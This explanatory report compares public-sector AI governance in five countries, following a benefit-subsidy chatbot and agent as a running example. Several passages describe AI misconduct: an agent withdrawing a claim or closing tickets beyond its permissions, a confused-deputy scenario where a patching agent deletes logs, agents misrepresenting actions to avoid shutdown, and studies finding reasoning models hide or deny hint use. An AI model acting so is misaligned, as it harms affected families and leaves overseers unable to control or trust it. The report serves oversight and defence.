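| Public register | A description of the system and its owner | An entry anyone can read | Journalists, researchers, legislators |
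| Incident report | An account of a failure | A severity level, a fix and a warning to others | The agency's response team or a central body |
| Route of appeal | A complaint from someone affected | An explanation, a new decision or compensation | The agency, a tribunal or an ombudsman |

Accountability measures depend on one another. An ombudsman who takes up a father's complaint about what a chatbot told his daughter needs a log to establish what it said. The log should also include the passage the application retrieved and the versions of the document, system prompt and model, because staff cannot tell from the answer alone whether a wrong figure came from an outdated document or the model made it up.

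### The United Kingdom

Under the ten principles of the UK Government's AI Playbook (2025), civil servants should know what AI can and cannot do, use it lawfully and ethically, keep it secure, keep meaningful human control, manage its whole life cycle, choose the right tool, be open, involve commercial colleagues from the start, learn the skills they need, and follow their organisation's policies with the right assurance.

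The fourth principle, on human control, normally requires a person to validate any high-risk decision that AI influences. A chatbot has to reply at once, so nobody can validate each answer first, and the Playbook moves human control to other stages. The agency tests the product fully before launch, checks the live tool regularly, and gives users a way to report problems, which a person then reviews. In the father's case, user reporting would probably fail because his daughter has no reason to doubt the answer. A regular check would catch the mistake only if staff asked the chatbot about the ceilings that had changed.

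Each project should nominate a senior responsible owner, who is accountable for its use of AI. The public organisation is always responsible for "any output or decision", even if a vendor built the chatbot, and that wording covers bad advice as well as bad decisions. The organisation should also show people, at the point where they use the system, how to report harm, and plan how to keep essential services running if it has to switch the AI off.

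Central departments and certain other public bodies must use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish a record of each tool in scope in a public register. Each record starts with a short, plain summary, followed by details of the tool's owner, workings, data, risks, human oversight and appeal routes. The Playbook describes the standard as covering tools used "in decision-making processes", but the standard also covers tools that deal directly with the public. A British financing chatbot would therefore need a record even though it makes no decisions. A journalist could learn from the record who owns the chatbot, but not whether it had misinformed anyone.

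The Playbook is out of date on automated decisions. It says data protection law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. New provisions replaced that rule on 5 February 2026, moving the law from a general prohibition to a more permissive regime with safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* explains that the stricter limits still apply to sensitive categories of data. A system that decided who gets a dialysis subsidy would probably still be subject to them, because it would process health data.

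### Canada

Canada's rules are the most mechanical of the five. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible, unless the head of the department names someone else. That official must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes into production. If the department fails to comply, the Treasury Board can impose any measure the Financial Administration Act allows.

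The directive would not cover a chatbot that only explains schemes, so suppose the agency builds a second tool that reads subsidy applications and recommends approval or refusal to an officer. The team answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The risk points, as a percentage of the maximum, put the system in one of four levels. The duties below come from the directive's April 2023 text:

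| Level | Score | Expert review | Who makes the final decision | Who approves operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

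From Level II upwards, a client who is denied a benefit must also receive an explanation of the decision.

Mitigation affects the level only if the team earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, which reduces the risk score by 15%. Suppose the subsidy tool has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays in Level III. With 62 (81%), its risk score falls to 95 × 0.85 = 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II. That one extra point removes the requirements for a human to make the final decision and for approval from the head of the department. Good mitigation should count, but such a sharp cut-off gives a team close to it a strong reason to look for one more point.

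The rule for unknown answers causes a worse problem. The Secretariat tells teams that don't know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for risk questions it rewards ignorance, because a team that hasn't found out whether a wrong refusal would be hard to reverse gets a lower risk score than a team that knows it would be.

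The team completes the assessment at the start of design and again before production, and must update it when the system's functions or scope change. GC HR and Pay's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)* (2026) is a published example covering a tool that helps with civil servants' pay cases.

The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of those amendments, kept the requirement that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. It proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and every time a person overrides the system, then use those records to correct it.

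For a chatbot outside the directive, the main text is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024). Under its "FASTER" principles, use should be fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. "Educated" means that staff learn the tool's strengths and limits, and "relevant" means that the tool meets a real need. To be accountable, institutions take responsibility for what the tool generates, including whether it is factual. They should also tell users that they are dealing with AI, test the system regularly and plan independent audits. The duty to explain applies only where a tool supports decision-making.

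None of this identifies the person who answers for the chatbot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) gives departmental chief data officers a lead role in adopting and governing AI, while chief information officers keep strategic responsibility for technology, information and data. Departments should also track and monitor their AI. But the chief data officer is not necessarily responsible for a particular chatbot, and the official who runs the subsidy programme may assume that someone in technology is. A department can avoid this confusion by naming a person responsible for each public AI system, whether or not the directive applies.

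Canada also has a public AI register. The government assembled the first version from existing sources, including published impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so the register could easily omit a system that had never appeared in them.

### Australia

Version 2.0 of Australia's AI policy requires an owner, a register entry and an impact assessment for each use case in scope. It also requires accountable officials, who answer for how the whole agency carries out the policy. The agency publishes a transparency statement explaining why and how it uses AI, how it monitors the systems, and whether the public deals with any of them directly.

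The impact assessment tool starts with a short screening in which the team describes the use case and rates the likelihood and severity of possible harms. If every risk is low, the team can usually stop there. Otherwise it works through questions on fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency, accountability and people's ability to contest outcomes. The policy covers AI that influences administrative decisions and AI that deals with the public without human review, so the financing chatbot would need an assessment and an owner, neither of which Canada's directive would require.

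Naming an accountable official helps only if the record is kept up to date. The Digital Transformation Agency, which wrote the policy, names the manager of its AI branch and its chief operating officer as accountable officials in its own transparency statement. The statement still assigns one set of duties to the chief technology officer, whom the AI branch manager replaced as an accountable official in an earlier revision. This probably causes little trouble inside a small agency, but an outsider cannot tell who now has those duties. The statement also still referred to version 1.1 of the policy after its last tracked change, on 1 May 2026. That was not necessarily a breach, because the first new duties had not yet begun.

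When drafters write an Australian law that allows fully automated decisions, a natural person must have ultimate responsibility for them, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The law usually treats the computer's decision as that of the responsible person, who is usually the minister or someone senior, such as the head of the department. This gives a court someone to hold responsible, but it does not ensure that anyone looked at the case, since a minister may legally "make" thousands of decisions without seeing any of them.

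### The United States

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer and publish an annual inventory of their AI uses. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put minimum practices in place for these systems:

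- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train and assess the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, with the ability to intervene
- offer remedies or appeals to people it affects
- consult users and the public

An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless it has a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after deciding in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must track its waivers, report them to OMB and publish a summary. These conditions create a record, but the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants to use the system, and the phrase "unacceptably impede" gives that official wide discretion.

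The memorandum also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration, if the chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can choose whether to take part. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

A subsidy tool that recommends refusals is clearly high-impact. The financing chatbot is harder to classify because the agency makes no decision based on its answer. The daughter does, however, and her decision affects her father's access to care. The definition could cover her decision, but an agency that wanted to avoid the minimum practices would argue that it covers only the government's own decisions.

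### Singapore

Singapore makes much less public. GovTech's playbook leaves governance to the ministry circulars and does not reproduce them. The public can see that rules on government use of LLMs exist, but not whom they make accountable, what agencies must log, or what happens after a wrong answer.

Confidential rules can still bind officials, and an internal auditor who has the circulars may find everything needed in them. The father cannot read them, so he would struggle to argue that an agency broke them. He can learn a little from the published security controls, which let outside services keep restricted data for no more than 24 hours. The agency therefore needs its own log if it wants to reconstruct an answer months later.

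### The wrong answer in five countries

Here is who would have to deal with the outdated income ceiling if an agency in each country ran the chatbot:

| Country | Who should notice | What the agency records | Who corrects it | Who explains it to the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | The project team, through regular checks and user reports | A public record of the tool; user reports | The senior responsible owner | The organisation, through the contact route it provides |
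| Canada | The department, through regular testing | Nothing specific under the directive | Whoever the department has put in charge | No clear duty, because the chatbot supports no decision |
| Australia | The use case owner, through monitoring | The use case in an internal register; incidents | The use case owner | The agency, through its complaints process |
| US | The agency, if it classes the chatbot as high-impact | An entry in the public inventory | The programme and the chief AI officer | The agency, if the chatbot is high-impact |
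| Singapore | The agency, through its own testing | Not public | Not public | Not public |

In all five countries the agency is in the best position to notice outdated answers, and the easiest way to do so is to make updating and testing the chatbot part of each rule change. The official who signs off a new ceiling could also sign off the updated document and a test question about it. Complaints are a weaker but still useful source. The feedback tool on Canada's main government website collects over 3,000 questions and answers a day, according to the Government of Canada (2025), and a cluster of confused comments about one benefit could reveal a bad answer.

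Correcting the document helps only later users. To reach earlier ones, the agency has to search its log for conversations where the chatbot quoted the old ceiling. If users never gave their names, the agency can only publish a notice and hope those affected read it. If each conversation had a reference number, the daughter could check whether the notice concerned hers.

### When advice is not a decision

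The strictest rules in these countries apply only when a decision is being made, and a chatbot that only gives advice does not make one. The boundary is clearest in Canada, where the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of what the directive covers. It covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, but not one that directs a client to government websites. The directive applies if an officer asks the financing chatbot about the ceiling while deciding the father's application, but probably not if his daughter asks the same question at home, even if both get the same wrong answer.

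This question remains open in Canada. In summer 2025 the Canadian Digital Service (2025) ran trials of AI Answers, a chatbot that gives short answers drawn only from government websites and links to those sites. It does more than direct people to a page, because the answer may be all they read, but it makes no administrative decision. It was still under development in May 2026, according to the Canada School of Public Service's *The AI Answers Solution, by Employment and Social Development Canada* (2026). The directive also does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays out several benefits, because the agency's founding law excludes it.

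There is a reasonable case for allowing formal appeals only against decisions, but it fails for people whom bad advice persuades not to apply. Leaflets, websites and helpline staff also make mistakes, and no government could offer a formal appeal against every answer. People who apply despite bad advice still receive a proper decision, with reasons and a right to challenge it. The people harmed by a chatbot with an outdated eligibility ceiling will be those who don't apply because of what it told them.

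Older law sometimes helps people who have been misled by a chatbot. In 2024 a civil tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger, Jake Moffatt, because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The British Playbook cites the ruling as a warning, and gives the example of a chatbot advising someone not to seek medical attention they need. But the case concerned a company, and governments often have more legal protection.

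In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a US Social Security official had wrongly told Ann Hansen that she did not qualify for a benefit, so she left without applying. When she learned that she did qualify, she applied and received the twelve months of back payments that the law allowed. The Supreme Court ruled that the official's mistake did not entitle her to any more. Congress later changed the Social Security Act so that a person who does not apply because of such misinformation can count as having applied on the day they received it. But the misinformation must come from an "officer or employee" of the Social Security Administration, and a chatbot is neither. The Canada Pension Plan has a better rule for this purpose, because it requires the minister to put right the effects of "erroneous advice" without specifying who or what gave it. Australia's scheme for defective administration can also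 compensate people for incorrect advice, but payment is discretionary.

Any of these routes requires evidence of what the chatbot told the user. Canada's generative AI guide tells institutions to keep personal information they use to make a decision about someone for at least two years, so the person can see and correct it. Since the chatbot makes no decision, that minimum does not apply to its log, and the guide warns against keeping personal information longer than necessary. An agency could delete the daughter's conversation after a month for good privacy reasons and destroy the only proof of the mistake. Letting users download a copy would protect them without requiring the government to store years of questions about people's illnesses. If the law allows backdating, the agency could also promise to treat anyone its chatbot wrongly discouraged from applying as if they had applied on the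 day of the conversation.

### When human review becomes a formality

For systems that do inform decisions, governments rely heavily on a human reviewer, but a reviewer may approve whatever the computer recommends, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), with volunteers in a simulated flight task. Some had an automated aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, those volunteers missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for those without an aid. They also often followed a wrong instruction from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it.

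Language models can have a similar effect. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Consultants who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Current models make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make review safer, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare errors.

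The evidence from government is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, including one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. This is only partly reassuring, because people may defer too much to both. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over the authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary.

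*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and makes a broader objection. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that a nominal reviewer makes a faulty system look acceptable while taking the blame for its mistakes. He proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

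Official guidance partly addresses the risk that human reviewers will defer to AI. The British Playbook says human input must be meaningful and reviewers must be able to spot risks and intervene. Ministers may use secondary legislation to define "meaningful" involvement, according to Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. M-25-21 requires agencies to train and assess operators of high-impact AI, and NIST's generative AI profile lists automation bias as a risk. The Digital Transformation Agency's own statement is less careful. It claims that using AI to assess applications and make recommendations to a human decision-maker helps reduce human bias, but does not mention that the human may defer to the recommendation.

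Making reviewers answerable for the result seems to help. *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), a follow-up experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found less automation bias among participants who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants held accountable for other things, such as speed, did not benefit in the same way. An agency that judges officers by how many cases they close should therefore expect weaker review than one that checks whether their decisions were right.

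Canada's proposal to record overrides would also help, but the number of overrides is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the subsidy tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. The override rate is 2% if the officer catches all 20 errors and 0.5% if the officer catches only five. In the second case, the officer approves 15 wrong recommendations but still has the right result in 98.5% of cases, and a manager who sees only the 0.5% might conclude that the tool is excellent. To measure how well the officer catches errors, the agency could insert 40 recommendations it knows are wrong and remove them before they affect anyone. If the officer catches ten, the review stops about a quarter of errors of that kind.

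The same test would work for staff who check samples of the financing chatbot's answers. They need the current rules from the officials who run the schemes, because the chatbot's documents may be out of date.

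## Limits on agents that can act

So far the financing chatbot has only answered questions. Suppose the agency connects it to the system that holds subsidy claims, so that it can file, change or withdraw a claim for a user. A woman writes that her father has moved and asks it to "get rid of the old details". She means the old address, but the agent withdraws his claim.

An output filter would probably not have stopped this. The agent sends the claims system a short command, perhaps the word "withdraw" and a reference number, which contains nothing abusive, medical or off-topic. The same command is correct when a user wants to withdraw a claim. By the time a filter checks the agent's reply to the user ("I've removed the old details"), the system has already withdrawn the claim.

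An agent's permissions matter more than the wording of the requests it receives, as a scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) illustrates. An organisation gives an agent that installs security patches write access to every file on its computers. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, which the insider is not authorised to delete. Engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with few rights gets a program with many rights to act for them. A filter for prompt injection might miss the request because it looks like ordinary maintenance. The organisation's mistake was to give a patching agent the power to delete logs.

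### Canada's four levels of autonomy

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* explains autonomy through the task of scheduling a meeting. The subsidy agent could work at any of the same levels:

| Level | Scheduling a meeting | Handling a subsidy claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations | The agent lists suitable schemes, and the user files the claim |
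| 2. Semi-autonomous | The AI proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval | The agent fills in the claim and waits for the user to approve it |
| 3. High autonomy | Told to arrange a meeting next week, the AI schedules it, logs its actions and notifies the user | Told to "apply for whatever my father can get", the agent files the claims |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | The AI notices that someone's availability has changed and proposes or makes a new booking within set limits | The agent notices that an income ceiling has risen and files a new claim unprompted |

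The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, because from Level 3 onward the agent acts before anyone sees what it will do. At Level 4 there may be no request to compare the action with.

An agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore separates autonomy from "action-space", the range of things an agent's tools and permissions let it do. For example, a Level 3 agent that can withdraw claims could cause a family to lose its subsidy, so it can do more harm than a Level 4 agent that can only move internal meetings. The Government of Canada attaches duties to the four impact levels in its directive on automated decisions, but not to its four levels of autonomy. Departments have to check separately whether the directive applies to their agent.

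### Bounded autonomy

Canada adds two principles for agents to the FASTER principles it already had for generative AI. One is bounded autonomy, which means limiting in advance the data, tools and actions an agent can use. Where possible the agent should start with permission only to view and draft, and a team should add the power to act only for the step that needs it. For the subsidy agent, the permissions might be:

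- read the scheme rules at any time
- read a claim after a user with rights to it has logged in
- draft changes to that claim
- submit a change once the user has confirmed it, with a permission that then expires

Withdrawing a claim is not on the list, so the agent's misunderstanding would have produced only a bad draft, and the father would still have his claim. The Government of Canada also wants users to see a label such as "draft only" and a short summary of what the agent can and cannot do. The daughter would then know to call an official if she wanted to withdraw the claim.

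Such a list is reliable only if software enforces it. A model can still make withdrawals that its system prompt forbids, so IMDA prefers access controls that prevent the agent from calling the tool at all. The claims system also has to check permissions before each action. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permissions it received at start-up. An attacker takes over a connected scheduling component and uses those old permissions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

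Each agent also needs its own identity. If three agents share one account, the log shows that the account changed a claim but not which agent did it. IMDA also recommends recording whom the agent was acting for, and as a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more rights than they have themselves. For example, if a daughter has no legal authority over her father's claim, an agent working for her should have none either. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle this poorly. They are mostly designed for one user with fixed rights, whereas an agent may serve many people or create further agents to do part of its work.

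Canada recommends rate limits too, and these can prevent a lot of damage because agents work quickly. Suppose a faulty update makes the subsidy agent submit five wrong changes a minute, and staff notice after two hours. By then it has damaged 600 claims. If the claims system had accepted only 20 changes an hour from the agent, the agent would have damaged 40.

Each agent needs an owner for as long as it exists. The Government of Canada advises departments to pause, reassign or deactivate a person's agents when that person leaves, unless someone else has explicitly taken them over. This is easy to neglect because an agent without an owner keeps working, so nobody has a reason to check it.

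### Recoverability

The second Canadian principle assumes that limits will sometimes fail, and that an attacker may eventually take over an agent, a tool or a credential. Staff should be able to pause the agent, see what it did and return the system to a safe state.

The first step is a log the agent cannot alter. The simplest way to create one is to have the claims system record every command it receives. If the agent kept the log itself, the log would be unreliable whenever the agent was confused, and a compromised agent could erase the evidence.

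The Government of Canada tells teams to log the name of each tool, the time, the outcome and the type of information passed, but to keep the actual values only when oversight, security or programme integrity requires them. This protects privacy, but a log without values won't show what an income figure was before the agent changed it. To correct errors as well as detect them, the agency therefore needs a protected history of each claim, which the guide's advice on versioning would provide.

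The stop mechanism has to be outside the agent. A stop button that sends the model a message works only if the model stops when told to, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. Cancelling the agent's credentials is safer, because the claims system then refuses its commands. The agent may still have closed an old claim without opening the new one, so Canada asks for a recovery plan as well as an off switch.

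Some actions cannot be fully undone. Staff could restore the father's withdrawn claim in a minute, but if the law counts entitlement from the new filing date, he might still lose several months of subsidy. For such cases, Canada recommends previews, human approval and a legal review of whether an agent should do the job.

An example in IMDA's framework shows how easily people overrate reversibility. Dayos, which sells business automation software, lets an agent resolve 60% of its internal IT tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. The company classes these as fully reversible and audits a sample biweekly. It can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but it can't undo what the person read in the meantime. The user who confirms the agent's proposal may also be the one who asked for access, in which case the confirmation is a weak security check.

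### The agent that closed tickets

The Government of Canada applies both principles to an agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. The agent is only supposed to draft, but in many ticketing systems a reply or a routing action can automatically mark a case as resolved. During a surge in demand the agent starts triggering closures, and some clients get incomplete service. These are the controls that the team had put in place:

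| Error | Control that deals with it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a poor reply | It has no permission to send, so an employee sees the draft first | Before the error |
| The agent sets a ticket to "closed" | It has no permission to change a ticket's status | Before the error |
| A permitted action makes the ticketing system close the ticket | An automatic pause and an alert to staff | Once a closure is triggered |
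| Clients are left without an answer | An activity log and a tested procedure for reopening tickets | After the error |
| The agent continues after the alert | A one-click stop button | After the error |

Of the safeguards that the Government of Canada says "worked as intended", only the recovery controls clearly did. The team had removed the agent's permission to change a ticket's status, but tickets still closed, presumably because the ticketing system closed them in response to an action the agent was allowed to take. A permission list therefore has to account for what each action triggers in other systems. The team could have checked this in a test environment, or turned off automatic closure for the agent's account. The guide gives no department, dates or figures for the case, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as evidence that the controls work.

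### What Australian agencies "must" and "should" do

The Digital Transformation Agency's addendum on agents covers much of the same ground in more detail. Because it supplements a standard that is itself only recommended, "must" here describes what an agency has to do to follow the addendum. The main demands are:

| Stage | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Make a human accountable for agents' decisions, maintain human oversight, explain how the system decides | Set up a layer that assigns tasks to agents and manages errors |
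| Memory | – | Define what agents may store and for how long, and protect it from leaks and tampering |
| Design | Define goals and the order of tasks, set identities and permissions, build in fail-safes | List each agent's tools, keep approvals for high-impact ones, map decision points |
| Data | Secure the exchange of data between agents | Route each task to the most suitable agent |
| Testing | Test robustness, and how agents work with tools, their environment and memory | – |
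| Monitoring | Monitor each agent continuously | Set up a central "control tower" |
| Shutdown | Decommission agents along with their memory and tools | – |

The division between compulsory and recommended measures is odd in places. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's criterion on permissions, an agent must have access only to the tools and information it needs. Listing the tools is only a "should", but an agency can hardly restrict access to them without a list. Kill switches and automatic rollback are under the compulsory criterion on fail-safes, but approval for high-impact tools is under a recommended one.

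Memory is a more serious case. The Digital Transformation Agency says agencies must test how accurately agents retrieve stored information and how well they update it, but its rules on what an agent may remember and when to delete it are only recommendations. An agency could confirm that its agent accurately recalls a father's diagnosis without deciding whether the agent should keep it. Privacy law would still apply, but the addendum would have been a good place to require that decision.

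The compulsory tests would be useful for the subsidy agent. To test its tools, the team checks whether the agent chooses "change" instead of "withdraw" and passes the right reference number. To test its environment, the team could make the claims system return errors and see whether the agent stops or looks for a way around its limits. To test its memory, the team could give the agent last year's income and this year's and see which one it puts on the form. The Digital Transformation Agency also bars agencies from moving beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed that their data is fit for the level of autonomy. A chatbot with an outdated income ceiling gives one user a wrong answer at a time, while an agent working at Level 4 could use that ceiling to amend every claim it can reach.

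### Singapore's two frameworks

IMDA wrote its framework for any organisation that deploys agents. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and version 1.5, with feedback from more than 60 companies, followed in May. The framework covers similar controls to Canada's guide but gives more help with deciding whether to use an agent at all. For example, the risk is greater if an agent can write as well as read, takes actions that are hard to undo, or is exposed to the open web. Some tasks are better left to software that follows fixed steps.

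GovTech's framework, set out in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), is for the central teams that govern AI in an organisation. It starts from what an agent can do, such as running code, making payments or managing files. It lists the risks of each capability and gives technical controls for each risk at one of three levels: cardinal controls that a team must adopt, standard ones that it should adopt or adapt, and best practices for high-risk systems. This is easier to maintain than separate rules for every tool, because many tools do the same thing and new ones keep appearing.

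The team then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and the organisation sets a minimum for both. Khoo and colleagues work through a hypothetical agent that builds web applications for people who cannot code. They score the risk of it deleting database tables or files at 3 for impact, because the agent only works in a test environment, and at 4 for likelihood, because a coding agent from the company Replit had already done something similar. In this example, the organisation's minimum is 3 on both scales, so it has to address the risk. Of the 48 risks that apply to this agent, 25 meet both minimums. For a simpler agent that researches topics on the web, 38 risks apply. A less conservative organisation has to address 10 of them, which lead to 17 controls.

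Requiring a risk to meet both minimums can exclude severe risks that are unlikely. With a minimum of 3 on each scale, a risk that scores 3 for both impact and likelihood needs controls, but one that scores 5 for impact and 2 for likelihood does not, even though multiplying the scores would rank it higher, at 10 against 9. For the subsidy agent, the excluded risk might be the loss of the whole claims database. An agency that uses the framework should keep every risk with the highest impact score on its list, however unlikely it seems.

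### Should an agent handle sensitive work at all?

Britain has guidance on a narrower kind of agent, which office staff build themselves with a vendor's tools. In *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology recommends starting with simple, predictable tasks and getting written approval from a manager or responsible officer before switching an agent on. The agent then goes into an inventory so that administrators know what is running. A department might also forbid agents to email reports to a group address, because the sender cannot know everyone on it. Agents should not make critical decisions without a human expert. The Government Digital Service's *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?* explores how a service could visibly separate a user's planning from actions that take effect, but this is a design idea, not a rule.

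The US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the document with the patching scenario, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. It recommends that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", a stricter limit than any in the digital agencies' guidance.

Taken literally, that restriction rules out the subsidy agent, which reads people's incomes and diagnoses. It is also hard to reconcile with the digital agencies' plans. Canada's guide suggests that an agent could check incoming applications against eligibility rules and pass unclear ones to a person. When Australia published its addendum a month after the joint guidance, Lucy Poole, a deputy chief executive at the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), mentioned agents that collect the information staff need to approve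 applications for services. Many such applications contain sensitive data. The cyber agencies were thinking mainly of attackers and critical systems, which may explain their caution, but Canadian and Australian departments still have conflicting advice from their own governments. In August, after an incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the restriction in advice to individuals. A department that wants to use an agent for benefit claims should at least record why it is departing from that advice and which limits make the risk acceptable.

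### Approval and fatigue

All of these governments rely on people to approve important actions, but an official who has to approve too many will stop reading them. Suppose the subsidy agent handles 400 claims a day and makes six changes to each. An official who approved every change would make 2,400 decisions a day, which would take ten hours at 15 seconds each. If the agent instead requested approval once per claim, just before submitting it, the official could spend 90 seconds on each claim in the same ten hours.

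Asking for fewer approvals is safer only if each request gives the reviewer enough information to judge it. A changed address and a changed bank account may each look harmless alone, but together they could mean that someone is diverting a payment. So the request should list everything the agent has changed on the claim, with the old and new values side by side.

| Source | What a person approves | How it deals with the workload |
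|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Any action that changes a system, unless its impact is demonstrably low and it is trivial to reverse | Departments plan and fund oversight, and address fatigue in the plan |
| Digital Transformation Agency | High-impact tools; people can also intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions | People may watch a running system and step in when needed |
| IMDA | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and others that users choose | Short requests, automated monitoring, and checks on how reviewers behave |
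| Australian Signals Directorate | High-stakes actions, after several agents have agreed | Several agents can approve moderate-stakes actions without a person |
| *AI Insights* | The agent itself, before anyone activates it | Monitoring and audits replace approval of each action |

Canada's rule is the most protective as written, but also the hardest to staff. Nearly every useful thing the subsidy agent does changes a record, so the exception for trivial actions will determine how many approvals are needed. The Government of Canada also suggests having experts occasionally do some of the agent's tasks by hand, which would show whether the agent has got worse and keep staff capable of judging it.

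In what the Digital Transformation Agency calls a human-on-the-loop model, an official monitors an agent's actions instead of approving them. This suits slow or reversible work, but it is a weak safeguard when the agent can finish a harmful action before the official can read an alert. Approval by several agents can also fail, because agents built on the same model may make the same mistake or all accept the same malicious instruction.

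IMDA gives the most practical advice on reviewer fatigue. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. Response times are probably more informative than override rates, because a reviewer who responds within three seconds can't have checked a complicated claim. IMDA also recommends that the system refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available, so a staff shortage slows the service without removing the safeguard.

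Limiting the damage an agent can do also reduces how often it needs approval. GovTech learned this with the coding agents it gave its own developers from October 2025. It first kept the agents away from critical systems and outside tools. It later let developers run them in sandboxes, closed environments where some commands no longer needed constant approval. The subsidy agent could similarly prepare claims on a copy of the record and request approval only before changing the real one.

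### Can a model's written reasoning serve as a record?

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Under the addendum, agencies must explain how an agentic system makes decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording the chain of thought as one way to do this, for example by telling the model to "think step-by-step". The agency also says that agents should produce auditable reasoning logs to support review and accountability. IMDA is more wary and warns that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain what an agent did.

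The difference matters when an agent recommends refusing a claim. Suppose the agent writes that the father's income is too high or too uncertain, but the deciding factor was an officer's old note in the file that reads "probably not eligible". Anyone who reads the log will check the income without questioning the note.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this kind of omission in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which IMDA cites. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation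 is not evidence of an honest one. In a second experiment, the team rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Asking the model afterwards may not help. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), William Walden extended the test by telling models to look out for unusual content in the question and allowing them to use hints. The models still denied relying on hints that had demonstrably changed their answers.

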